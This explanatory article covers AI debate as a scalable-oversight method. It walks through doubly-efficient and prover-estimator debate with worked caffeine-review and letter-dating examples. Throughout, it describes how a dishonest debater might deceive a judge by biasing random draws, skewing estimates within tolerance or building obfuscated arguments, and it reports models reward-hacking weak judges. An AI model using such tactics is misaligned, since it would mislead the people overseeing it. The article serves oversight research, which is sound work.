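# AI debate over probability estimates instead of verdicts

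## How AI debate works and what a probability can mean in it

AI debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a judge decides which did better, and both systems learn from that decision as their reward. The judge is a person, or a program that can consult people, and usually knows much less about the question than the debaters. Researchers consider debate a method of scalable oversight, the study of how people can give accurate feedback to systems more capable than themselves.

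In *Writeup*, a report on experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training an AI system on the approval of human raters to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The AI system, like the physicist, then has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect answers. Debate adds a second, equally capable system that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes.

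### The 2018 proposal

The game comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who were at OpenAI at the time. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one, but the interesting debates are the ones where they disagree.

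Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each debater chose the reply most damaging to the other side, the judge only has to settle a small point about passports, and nobody has to list the beaches, prices or February weather. A debater who switches answers loses, because proposing Hawaii instead of Alaska, for example, would concede that Bali beat Alice's first answer.

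The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large for anyone to read, and a debate follows one path down it. A subclaim is a statement offered in support of a larger claim. A decomposition is a set of subclaims together with a rule for what their truth implies about the larger claim. Irving and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the task of counting the prime numbers up to some large limit. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together fix the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until the dispute concerns a single number. This takes twenty rounds for a limit of about a million. The judge has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that one number is prime.

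The proposal rests on a conjecture: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." It calls this an empirical matter and supports it with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. With perfect play, a judge who can check only short arguments can decide every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains whatever a computer can solve in a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it tempting to conclude that people could therefore supervise AI systems that solve such problems, and argues that research on oversight should centre on learning.

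Early tests of debate had mixed results. In the 2018 paper, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. Debate was harder to get working with people. Barnes and colleagues gave human judges ten minutes to read a debate between two people who understood a physics problem well, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time. In free-form debates, the dishonest side too often dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of its case, so the researchers made the debaters pick one claim per round and had the judge decide the whole debate on the last,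 very narrow claim.

More recent work has used language models as debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. AI judges weaker than the debaters showed no comparable gain in most settings.

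### Rewards, guarantees and hidden flaws

Debate is a zero-sum game, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker language model votes eight times on whether she is right. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. These rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the incentives are the same. The debaters have opposing goals because if both were rewarded for appearing honest, they would have an incentive to agree on a consistent lie.

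In this experiment debate training reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 percent, against 72.6 percent for a model trained to convince the judge without an opponent. The gap widened later, as the model without an opponent learned to exploit the judge and its accuracy fell, while accuracy under debate held up. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of Bob's criticisms. The judge favoured long answers, so without a limit Bob wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate.

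Theorists need a formal model of the human judge to work out in advance which debate rules favour the truth. They use a human judgement oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. Its answer to "Does this study contain a clear methodological flaw?" may be "yes" today and "no" tomorrow, just as two reasonable readers might disagree. Some proofs assume for simplicity that the same question always gets the same answer. The debaters can also consult the oracle, which in practice means predicting what a person would say. Only the judge's questions to the oracle take up human time, so a good protocol limits their number.

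Two guarantees then describe what the rules achieve:

- Completeness means that an honest debater with a true answer does well against any opponent. If Alice says that 13 is prime and defends this correctly, nothing Bob says can make her lose.
- Soundness means that a debater with a false answer cannot do well against an honest opponent. If Alice says that 15 is prime, Bob answers "three times five" and wins.

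Neither promise can be absolute when chance plays a part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the judge to accept a true claim with probability at least *c*, which is above one half, and a false one with probability at most *s*, which is below one half. Any fixed gap is enough, because one can repeat the debate many times and take the majority result. Soundness may hold for every question, or it may only keep errors rare over a large collection of questions. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, treat this difference as important for training.

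Both guarantees are of little use if honest play is too hard to find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires that debaters with realistic computing power be able to reach the point where honesty is each side's best strategy. The 2018 game has trouble meeting this requirement because of obfuscated arguments, which are known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate with any feasible amount of computation. The honest debater cannot name the bad step, so a judge who expects to be shown it may accept the conclusion.

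Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were then studying. The dishonest debater defends a doubtful answer with a subclaim that has about an even chance of being true, defends that subclaim in the same way, and continues until the error could be anywhere. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. This is a statement of probability, which the 2018 rules give the judge no good way to use.

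### Where a verdict fits badly

A debate about counting primes suits a verdict because it comes down to whether one number is prime. The claim that a drug works, by contrast, may rest on forty trials, none of them conclusive. In the 2018 game, refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, so a debater could overturn a sound conclusion by finding the one bad trial among the forty. To address this, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge, and that only experiments could show whether such debates work.

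A related problem arises when a debater doesn't know the answer. Alice might truthfully say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. The judge should reward her if she can justify this, but if judges accept the claim too easily, every debate will end with it. When debaters can only answer yes or no, they have no option between a firm answer and a refusal to answer. An estimate of 55 percent lets them express weak confidence while still committing to a specific number.

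Claims about chance are hard to debate for another reason: every step can be plausible even when the whole is extremely unlikely. Suppose Alice must report a typical run of fifty coin tosses and reports fifty heads. Bob has to point to a false step, but there is none, since heads is a plausible result for each toss. Yet the probability of the whole run is about one in a quadrillion. Irving and colleagues describe the same trick in simulations that contain random noise, where a dishonest debater picks the noise so that each step looks plausible and the outcome is absurd. They left open how to design a debate for such cases.

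If debaters state probabilities but the rest of the game stays the same, the game rewards exaggeration, as Barnes and Christiano explain. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98 percent while the other says 99.99 percent. In 98 cases out of 100, the claim turns out to be true, the higher estimate looks better, and a judge who must name a winner names the exaggerator. Systems trained to win as often as possible will therefore learn to exaggerate. The game's designer has to reward the accuracy of the estimate itself, and how to measure accuracy depends on what the probability is about.

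### Three things a number can mean

A probability can be a prediction about what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) consider a debater who gives a probability of 75 percent that a certain study has a clear methodological flaw. The number predicts that three out of four human raters would say the study has one, which can be tested by asking them. With a hundred raters, chance alone will move the result by about four percentage points, and a larger panel narrows that margin. But the poll cannot establish whether the study is flawed. If most raters share a mistaken idea about statistics, a debater can predict their answers perfectly and the conclusion will still be wrong.

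The same words can instead describe an AI's uncertainty about a settled fact that it cannot work out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of whether a given range of integers contains a factor of a very large composite number. The answer is fixed and does not depend on any rater's opinion. If an AI says 10 percent, that figure reflects the limits of its own computation. A system with more computing power could properly give a different figure, and one that found a factor in the range would say 100 percent. It is hard to fault a single estimate of this kind, but estimates on many similar questions can be tested by checking whether about a tenth of the claims rated at 10 percent turn out to be true, or whether somebody can pick out in advance the ones where the estimate is too low.

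A coin that has landed under a cup resembles this case, except that the debaters lack evidence that no calculation would supply. Irving and colleagues remark that a debate about such a coin is useless if nobody ever reveals it.

The number may also be a forecast, such as "There is a 70 percent chance of rain in London next Saturday." Raters can give opinions and computers can run weather models, but nobody will know whether it rains until Saturday. Even then, a dry day does not prove that 70 percent was wrong, and two AIs that gave 60 and 70 percent could both still defend their figures. It takes a long record of forecasts to show which AI is more accurate. Waiting for outcomes is also a problem for training, because a reward that depends on an event ten years away comes too late to teach the system anything.

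It is easy to confuse these meanings without noticing. Suppose an AI says "75 percent" about the flawed study. It may expect three quarters of the raters to say the flaw is real and the rest to disagree. Or it may be 75 percent sure that the flaw is real, and expect every rater to see it if it is. If a hundred raters are asked and all of them say the flaw is real, an AI that predicted a split was wrong, but this is the result that an AI using the second meaning thought most likely.

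## A review of caffeine studies, debated one judgement at a time

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and asks an AI system to review the literature. She writes a plan in which the system searches for studies, drops any with a clear methodological flaw, keeps only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and pools their results with standard statistical methods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this example in 2023 to explain doubly-efficient debate, in which one AI states probabilities and the other may challenge them.

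Much of the plan is mechanical, but whether a flaw is "clear" is a question for the human judgement oracle, which here picks a person at random and returns that person's answer. If the researcher ran the plan twice with different people answering, it might keep different studies and reach different conclusions. The debaters therefore argue about the probability that the plan ends in "yes, caffeine helps". Alice claims it is at least two thirds, and Bob disputes this.

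They work through the plan one step at a time. When they reach a study with doubtful methods, the rules are as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that a random person would say the study has a clear flaw. In the example she says 75 percent.
2. Each AI supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and, if the sum is above 1, subtract 1.
3. If the result is 0.75 or less, Alice records "flawed" and drops the study. Otherwise she keeps it.
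4. Bob, the challenger, either lets the debate continue to the next step or stops it.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks a large sample of people the question about this one study. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the conclusion at the end of the record without having to consult any humans.

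"Doubly-efficient" means that the judge needs only a few human answers and the honest debater can win with not much more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone. A dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power.

### Why the AIs draw the answer together

If Alice always recorded the likelier answer, the review could reach a different conclusion than if random people made the decisions. Suppose there are forty studies, and for each one 75 percent of people would see a clear flaw. Alice would drop all forty, whereas random people would keep about ten.

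The debaters cannot follow every possibility either, because including or excluding each of forty studies gives about a trillion possible reviews. A random draw at each step leads to one of these reviews, and each review is as likely to come up as it would be if random people had answered.

Either debater could bias the review by making the draw alone. Alice could give an honest estimate of 75 percent for every study and then record "not flawed" whenever the study favours caffeine. Each entry would be plausible, and Bob would have no false number to attack. This is the same trick as in the run of fifty heads. Bob could do the same in the other direction.

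To keep the draw fair, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the result is the sum of the two without its whole-number part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, they add up to 1.43, so the result is 0.43, and Alice records "flawed" because this is below 0.75. One honest debater is enough to keep the draw fair, because if either number is truly random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other number is.

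This works only if neither AI can choose its number after seeing the other's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination, in which a debater can question a separate copy of its opponent. With language models, the copy can be the same model run again without the earlier messages. A random draw by an outside program would also work.

### Why Bob can only stop the debate

Bob cannot propose numbers or overrule an entry. If he could, somebody would have to check his numbers too, and a dishonest Bob could keep an honest Alice busy with one dispute after another. When he stops the debate, the result depends only on whether Alice's last number was right, so he should stop only where he expects her to lose.

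Bob sees the result of the draw before he decides whether to stop the debate. Suppose the draw has removed the one study that supported his side. He can stop the debate, but the judge will not consider whether the draw was unlucky for him. The judge will ask people about the study, find that about 75 percent of them see a flaw, and declare Alice the winner. If Alice's number is accurate, the proof shows that Bob has at most a one in fifty chance of winning this way.

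The rule also limits the human work to a single step, however long the review is. In the simplest case, people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out the entire review, Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge asks one person about that step. When people disagree, the judge has to measure how often people see a flaw in the study, because one person who sees none doesn't refute the claim that three quarters of people would see one.

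### How small errors add up

No sample measures a frequency exactly, so the judge has to allow Alice some tolerance. A dishonest Alice can use it to shift every number slightly in her favour. Whether this helps her depends on how the review combines individual judgements into a conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the average and the parity of a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. Parity is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. If the probability of each person's answer shifts by a tenth of a percentage point, the average shifts by at most that much. When a thousand people's answers are all certain, the parity is certain too. But if each answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the parity is wrong 43 percent of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask for a statistic like parity,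 since a mistake about one person reverses it.

They capture the difference with a number *K*. Let *M* be the procedure, *O* the true human judgement oracle, and *O′* any other oracle, whose answers have slightly different probabilities. The procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if, for every question put to it,

|P(*M* ends in yes with *O*) − P(*M* ends in yes with *O′*)| < *K* × (the largest difference between *O* and *O′* in the probability of any single answer).

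If every human answer probability shifts by at most *e*, the probability of the final result shifts by at most *K* times *e*. A procedure that picks one of a thousand questions at random and reports the answer has a *K* of about 1. A procedure that reports whether the number of yes answers to a thousand questions is odd or even has a *K* of about a thousand. *K* cannot grow faster than the number of steps, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call *T*.

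They give no value of *K* for the caffeine review, and it would depend on the evidence. If caffeine has a large effect and most trials agree, including or excluding a particular study changes little. If the pooled effect is so close to the threshold for statistical significance that dropping any one of many studies would reverse the conclusion, *K* grows with the number of those studies. Nobody knows which case applies before doing at least part of the review.

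### What the theorem guarantees

The main result, Theorem 6.2, applies to a *K*-Lipschitz procedure that ends in "yes" with a probability above two thirds when the correct answer is yes, and below one third when it is no. It makes no promise about questions where the probability lies in between. For the rest, it guarantees the following:

- Completeness is 3/5, so an honest Alice with a true claim wins with a probability of at least 60 percent.
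- Soundness is 2/5, so against an honest Bob she wins with a false claim at most 40 percent of the time.
- The judge needs a number of human answers proportional to *K*², which does not depend on the length of the review.

If each debate has a 60 percent chance of reaching the right result, the majority result of about 130 debates is right 99 percent of the time.

The proof uses three margins of error, all of which depend on a quantity *d* that Brown-Cohen and colleagues set to 150*K*. The table shows these margins in percentage points, along with the number of people the judge has to ask. The logarithm is natural.

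| Quantity | Formula | *K* = 1 | *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error an honest Alice may make | 1/(8*d*) | 0.08 points | 0.008 points |
| Judge's tolerance | 1/(4*d*) | 0.17 points | 0.017 points |
| Gap at which an honest Bob stops | 1/(2*d*) | 0.33 points | 0.033 points |
| Human answers after a stop | 192*d*² log 100 | 20 million | 2 billion |

If *K* = 1, then *d* is 150. An honest Alice's number may be off by up to 1/1200. At least 49 times out of 50, the judge's sample is off by no more than another 1/1200. Together the errors are then at most 1/600, the judge's tolerance, so an honest Alice will almost always survive a challenge. Bob makes his own estimate of the probability and stops when it differs from Alice's by 1/300 or more. He waits for this wider gap because his estimate is also uncertain and Alice would win if he stopped too early.

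A dishonest Alice can therefore get away with small distortions, but Bob is almost certain to stop once a number is wrong by half a percentage point. Because of the Lipschitz condition, all the smaller distortions together can raise her chance of winning by at most *K*/*d*, or 1/150, even if there are a million of them.

Her 40 percent chance of winning with a false claim is the sum of four parts. The procedure itself contributes 1/3, because it may end in "yes" that often even when the answer is no. Her small distortions add the 1/150. Another 1/25 covers the chance that Bob or the judge's sample misses a large error, and the last 1/50 covers the chance that Bob stops by mistake at a step where her number was good enough.

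### Twenty million answers

The judge's sample for *K* = 1 is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million human answers. If Alice says 75 percent, she wins a challenge only if between 74.83 and 75.17 percent of these answers agree that the study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the number of human answers constant, meaning that it does not grow with the length of the task, but it can still be very large.

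This number is so large partly because the proof uses a loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives the same confidence with a sixth of the answers, about 3.3 million. The choice of *d* matters more. If *d* is 20*K* instead of 150*K*, the same argument still gives a completeness of about 0.59 and a soundness of about 0.44. The judge's tolerance for *K* = 1 widens to 1.25 percentage points, and with Hoeffding's inequality fewer than 60,000 answers are enough. However, the narrower gap between completeness and soundness means more repetitions are needed. Collecting 60,000 opinions about one study is also still far beyond any normal research budget.

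Google DeepMind also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the constants in this version differ from those in the paper, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. The figure of twenty million therefore applies to the protocol as printed in the paper.

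The documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* (2023), lists further differences. The Lean version focuses on correctness and counts only questions to the oracle as time. It also defines the Lipschitz condition a little differently, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) includes the code for a single step. Bob accepts or rejects Alice's probability before an outside coin determines the result, so neither AI can tamper with the result. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

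Instead of holding a debate, people could make every judgement themselves. This takes at most *T* human answers, where *T* is the number of steps, and gives the right result more than two thirds of the time, compared with 60 percent for a single debate. Debate saves human work only when *K*² is well below *T*, so for a review with a million judgements, *K* has to be far below a thousand. If *K* is as large as *T*, a challenge takes on the order of *T*² answers, and the judge would do better to ignore the debaters and carry out the plan.

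The constants make the break-even point much higher. With the printed values and *K* = 1, debate requires less human work only for tasks with more than 20 million human judgements. A review of forty studies may involve a few hundred. The theorem is therefore better read as describing how human work grows. If tasks become longer while *K* stays the same, the human work per debate does not increase. The theorem does not show that debate would save time on a literature review of ordinary size.

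The scheme takes less human work than you would expect from these numbers, because the judge asks people only during training, and only after Bob has stopped a debate. After training, the two AIs still debate, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

A designer could also define "what people would say" more narrowly, as the opinion of a fixed panel of a hundred experts who always give the same answer to the same question. The judge could then ask all hundred and know the exact share, but the debaters would have a harder time. If 76 of the experts see a flaw and Alice said 75 percent, her error is six times the tolerance for *K* = 1, and she loses.

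### What the two AIs must be able to do

The guarantee requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that people could check if they had enough time, so obfuscated arguments cause no trouble here. The record has few enough steps that Bob can check them all and find the one that is wrong.

In another version of the protocol, the researcher only asks whether caffeine helps, and Alice writes a plan and justifies each part of it. The debate then covers both checking the justification and carrying out the plan, and Bob can stop at any step of either. People must still be able to verify the justification by reading it carefully.

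This leaves out much of what makes a highly capable system useful. An AI may reach a conclusion through a computation that runs quickly but has no record short enough for people to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such computations as an open problem. Li and colleagues describe doubly-efficient debate as working for debaters with realistic computing power but solving a more limited class of problems than researchers had hoped.

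The requirement for accurate predictions is at least as strict. With *K* = 1, an honest Alice has to know to within a twelfth of a percentage point what share of people would see a flaw. If she says 75 percent and the true share is 76, Bob can stop the debate and win, even though her conclusion about caffeine is correct and her error was unintentional.

In the proof, she gets her estimate by simulating many human answers at every step. For a review with a thousand steps, the formula gives about 50 million answers per step. This takes no human time, but it helps only if the simulated people resemble the real ones, since a larger sample from a biased simulation is still biased. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming an accurate simulation may attribute too much power to AI systems, and they ask whether approximately correct predictions could be enough.

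The theorem also does not correct mistakes that people share, since Bob cannot fault an estimate that accurately predicts those mistakes. When presenting the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues name this as a problem for future research, because debaters may learn to look for questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Even when human answers are fixed, the judge has to find the disputed step and read what Alice wrote there. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this effort as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and transcript combined, to decide correctly.

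The main construction uses a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose a computation takes about a million gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts or gives the address of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 20-bit address, the gate's output and its two inputs, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs. The judge therefore reads 23 bits of a transcript of more than a million. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, so doubling the size of the computation adds one bit.

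The same technique works for the judge's own reasoning. If the rules of a debate would require the judge to do a long calculation, Alice can write it out and Bob can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits for any problem that debate can decide efficiently. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge has to read at least log *n* bits, because Bob could not otherwise direct the judge to each possible place.

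These 23 bits can't replace the 20 million answers, because the judge in the 2026 model never has to measure how often people would say yes. That model gives both debaters unlimited computing power, and each bit is a settled fact that the judge can look up once. Still, the comparison shows that almost all the human work in the caffeine debate goes into measuring one probability precisely, while finding the disputed step in a long argument takes little work.

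### Checking the review without Bob

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) asks whether the judge needs a second AI at all. It objects that debate requires two systems with equal abilities, at least one of which is truthful. The objection about equal abilities applies better to the 2018 game than to doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But that guarantee still depends on one debater being honest. If Alice skews her numbers and Bob fails to stop her, nothing else in the protocol will expose her.

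Cryptographers have long known how a single powerful system can prove to a weak checker that it did a calculation correctly. Their methods rely on a precise description of every step, which human judgement lacks, and the classical theorems fail once a calculation includes questions to a black box.

Chen and colleagues get around this by assuming that the calculation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. Suppose the caffeine review involves a thousand judgements and its conclusion would survive any fifty errors. Alice first commits to a full list of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, so she cannot change an entry later. She then gives a short proof that the review, using these answers, leads to her conclusion. The judge picks entries at random and asks people whether they are right. If the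 conclusion is false, more than fifty of the thousand entries must be wrong, so each check has at least a 5 percent chance of finding one. After 90 checks, the chance of missing all of them is below 1 percent.

Ninety human answers is far more practical than twenty million, but the two protocols make different assumptions. Chen and colleagues treat the oracle as a fixed function, so each question has one correct answer. They suggest handling disagreement by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this multiplies the number of answers needed and works badly when people are almost evenly divided. Someone would also have to turn the plan into an exact circuit before the process begins, which is difficult for a literature review described in ordinary language. The fingerprint protects only against an AI that cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version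 that is secure against unlimited computing power, but the number of human answers it needs grows with the number of levels at which later questions depend on earlier answers.

A separate result replaces the assumption of robustness with the assumption that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, a simple algebraic formula. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points, so a single check at a random point is almost certain to expose a false list of answers. This could be useful for a database, which can be translated into such a formula by a standard method, but nobody has shown that human opinions about flawed studies can be translated this way.

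Robustness resembles the *K*-Lipschitz condition, but it concerns a few completely wrong answers rather than small shifts in all of them. It is even closer to stability, the condition that prover-estimator debate relies on. Li and colleagues show that robustness implies a form of stability, but they consider the two frameworks incomparable because Chen and colleagues' framework requires the whole circuit in advance.

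Some such condition is unavoidable with a single AI. Chen and colleagues point to a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for every calculation that consults an oracle. If one wrong answer among a million can reverse the result, random checks will almost certainly miss it, so the judge has to check all million. A second AI solves this problem as long as human answers are fixed, because Bob can find the wrong answer and show it to the judge, who then needs to ask only one person.

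## Prover-estimator debate, played through on three subclaims

In an obfuscated argument, Bob can't find the wrong step, so he can't show it to the judge. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) instead requires him only to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and rewards Alice for showing that his estimates are off. Alice is called the prover and Bob the estimator. The rules and payoffs below come from the July 2026 revision, which corrected the protocol's main theorem.

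The roles are reversed from the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Bob now states the probabilities, and Alice, who still has the answer, attacks them.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the answer | Alice | Alice |
| Who states probabilities | Alice | Bob |
| Who challenges them | Bob | Alice |
| What 75 percent means | Three in four people would say yes | Bob is 75 percent sure that the subclaim is true |
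| What settles a challenge | A large sample of human answers | Bob's own later estimates and, at the end, one human answer |

One person's answer is enough to end a prover-estimator debate because every subclaim is either true or false, and the human judgement oracle always gives the same answer about the same subclaim.

### The rules

A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no.
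2. Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. An outside program draws "yes" or "no" with that probability, and Alice receives an opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, about right or too high. She also offers a set of subclaims, which a rule known to both AIs combines into a verdict on the larger claim.
4. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every possible combination of true and false.
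5. The program draws one of these combinations, and the rule turns it into "true" or "false" for the larger claim. Alice gains or loses according to how this result compares with the probability she criticised in step 3.
6. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue. Bob's marginal probability for it, meaning its probability taken alone, is now the number in dispute, and the debate returns to step 3.
7. Once the disputed subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge, Alice says for the last time whether Bob's number is too low, about right or too high. A person's answer then takes the place of the draw.

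The game is again zero-sum. Before the person answers in step 7, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate provides the evidence the person needs, so Alice can't adjust her evidence to suit the path the debate has taken.

Bob needs a joint distribution because subclaims can be correlated. If an expert forger may have faked a document, for instance, the tests of its paper and its ink will probably both pass or both fail, and two separate percentages can't show that. In the 2025 description, Bob accounts for this correlation by giving his estimates in order, each of which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.

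In step 3, Alice has to commit to a prediction of which way Bob will move once he has to look at the details. She does this before she sees the new estimates, and she earns nothing by pointing out a contradiction afterwards.

### What each round pays

Let *d* be the number of times Alice splits a claim into subclaims. The rounds count down from *d* to 0, and a person decides round 0. In round *k* Alice receives

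*r*ᵏ × (her call) × (result − Bob's previous estimate).

Her call is +1 for "too low", 0 for "about right" and −1 for "too high". The result is 1 if the larger claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The factor *r* is 1/ρ, where ρ, the stability of the decomposition, limits how much errors in the subclaims can grow by the time they reach the conclusion. The opening reward for a match is *r*ᵈ⁺¹.

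Suppose Bob first says 60 percent, Alice calls this too low, and Bob's estimates for the subclaims then imply 90 percent. On average the result exceeds his previous estimate by 0.3, so Alice gains an average of 0.3 times the stake for that round. If she had said "too high", she would have lost the same amount. If Bob's new estimates also imply 60 percent, she gains nothing on average, whichever she said.

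All these payoffs come from Bob's mistakes. A prover facing an estimator who makes no mistakes would earn zero in every round, whether her answer was right or wrong, so she would have no reason to give the right one. The opening reward gives her a reason, because the draw will usually match the correct answer when Bob's first estimate is accurate.

### A letter from before 1800

The following game is an illustration, and its figures are our own arithmetic from the rules above. Alice claims that a letter dates from before 1800. She offers three subclaims:

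- The watermark belongs to a paper mill that closed before 1800.
- The handwriting matches that of dated letters from the 1780s.
- The ink is of a kind that went out of use before 1800.

The claim counts as true if at least two of the subclaims are true. In fact, all three are true. A person can judge any of them directly, so there is only one round of splitting and *d* is 1.

It takes two false subclaims to overturn the conclusion. If each of the three subclaims has a 10 percent chance of being false, those chances add up to 30 percent, and because each failure of the conclusion requires two false subclaims, the conclusion can fail at most 15 percent of the time. That is 1.5 times the chance for a single subclaim, so the stability ρ is 1.5 and *r* is 2/3. The opening reward is worth up to 4/9, or 0.444, and the stake is 0.667 in round 1 and 1 in the last round.

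**Bob is honest.** He knows the letter is genuine and says 100 percent. The draw matches Alice's answer, and she receives 0.444. Bob then gives 100 percent to the combination in which all three subclaims are true. The result matches his prediction, so round 1 adds nothing to Alice's score. Alice picks the watermark and the person confirms it, which also adds nothing, so her total is 0.444.

**Bob says 60 percent.** He knows this is too low, but a lower number makes Alice's opening reward less likely. She now receives it only 60 percent of the time, so it is worth 0.267 on average. She says his estimate is too low and offers the same three subclaims.

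Bob wants to avoid contradicting himself, so his new estimates must leave the conclusion a 40 percent chance of being false. He also wants each subclaim to look as likely as possible, because Alice will pick one of them and a person will confirm it. His best distribution is this:

| Watermark | Handwriting | Ink | Probability | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 60% | True |
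| True | False | False | 13.3% | False |
| False | True | False | 13.3% | False |
| False | False | True | 13.3% | False |

Each subclaim is true in the first row and in one other row, so its marginal probability is 73.3 percent. Bob can't do better. Whenever the conclusion fails, at least two subclaims are false, so a 40 percent chance of failure means the three chances of falsehood add up to at least 80 percent. At least one subclaim therefore has at least a 26.7 percent chance of being false, and Alice can choose that one.

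Since Bob has been consistent, Alice receives zero on average from round 1. She then picks the watermark and says 73.3 percent is too low. The person says the subclaim is true, so she receives 1 − 0.733, or 0.267. Her total is 0.267 + 0 + 0.267 = 0.533. That is 0.089 more than she would have received if Bob had been honest, and Bob's score is lower by the same amount.

If Bob had treated the subclaims as independent, he would have had to give each one about 56.7 percent to reach 60 percent for the conclusion, and Alice's total would have risen to 0.700. By letting the subclaims fail in pairs, Bob hides as much of his false estimate as the majority rule allows.

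These totals are averages, and a single game can differ considerably from them. When Bob says 60 percent and stays consistent, the draw in round 1 gives Alice either 0.267 or −0.4. If she also misses the opening reward, she can finish at −0.133 despite being right at every step, which happens in 16 percent of games. The 0.089 reaches twice the standard error of the average only after about eighty games, so the incentive becomes visible only over many debates.

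### Why the stakes grow towards the end

Bob's estimate was off by 40 percentage points for the letter, but by only 26.7 points for each subclaim. If every stake were 1, Alice would end up with 1 if Bob were honest, and with 0.6 + 0 + 0.267 = 0.867 if he estimated 60 percent. Bob would therefore gain 0.133 by understating the probability.

Raising the stakes by a factor of 1.5 at each level makes up for this. An error of 40 points in round 1, at a stake of 0.667, carries the same penalty as an error of 26.7 points in the last round, at a stake of 1. Bob therefore can't reduce his penalty by putting off being accurate. The opening stake is lower still, so if he says 60 percent, he takes 0.178 from Alice at the start and has to give back 0.267 later.

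The 2025 scoring was cruder. Alice won or lost the full stake of a round depending on whether she had correctly predicted an inconsistency, and the stakes more than doubled each round. Brown-Cohen and Irving explained that the round in which Bob finally had to be accurate therefore outweighed all the earlier ones combined. In the example here, the last stake is 1 and the two earlier ones add up to 1.11. The last stake doesn't need to outweigh the others because the revised payoffs depend on the size of Bob's error, and his loss from an error in one round cancels what he gained from it in the round before.

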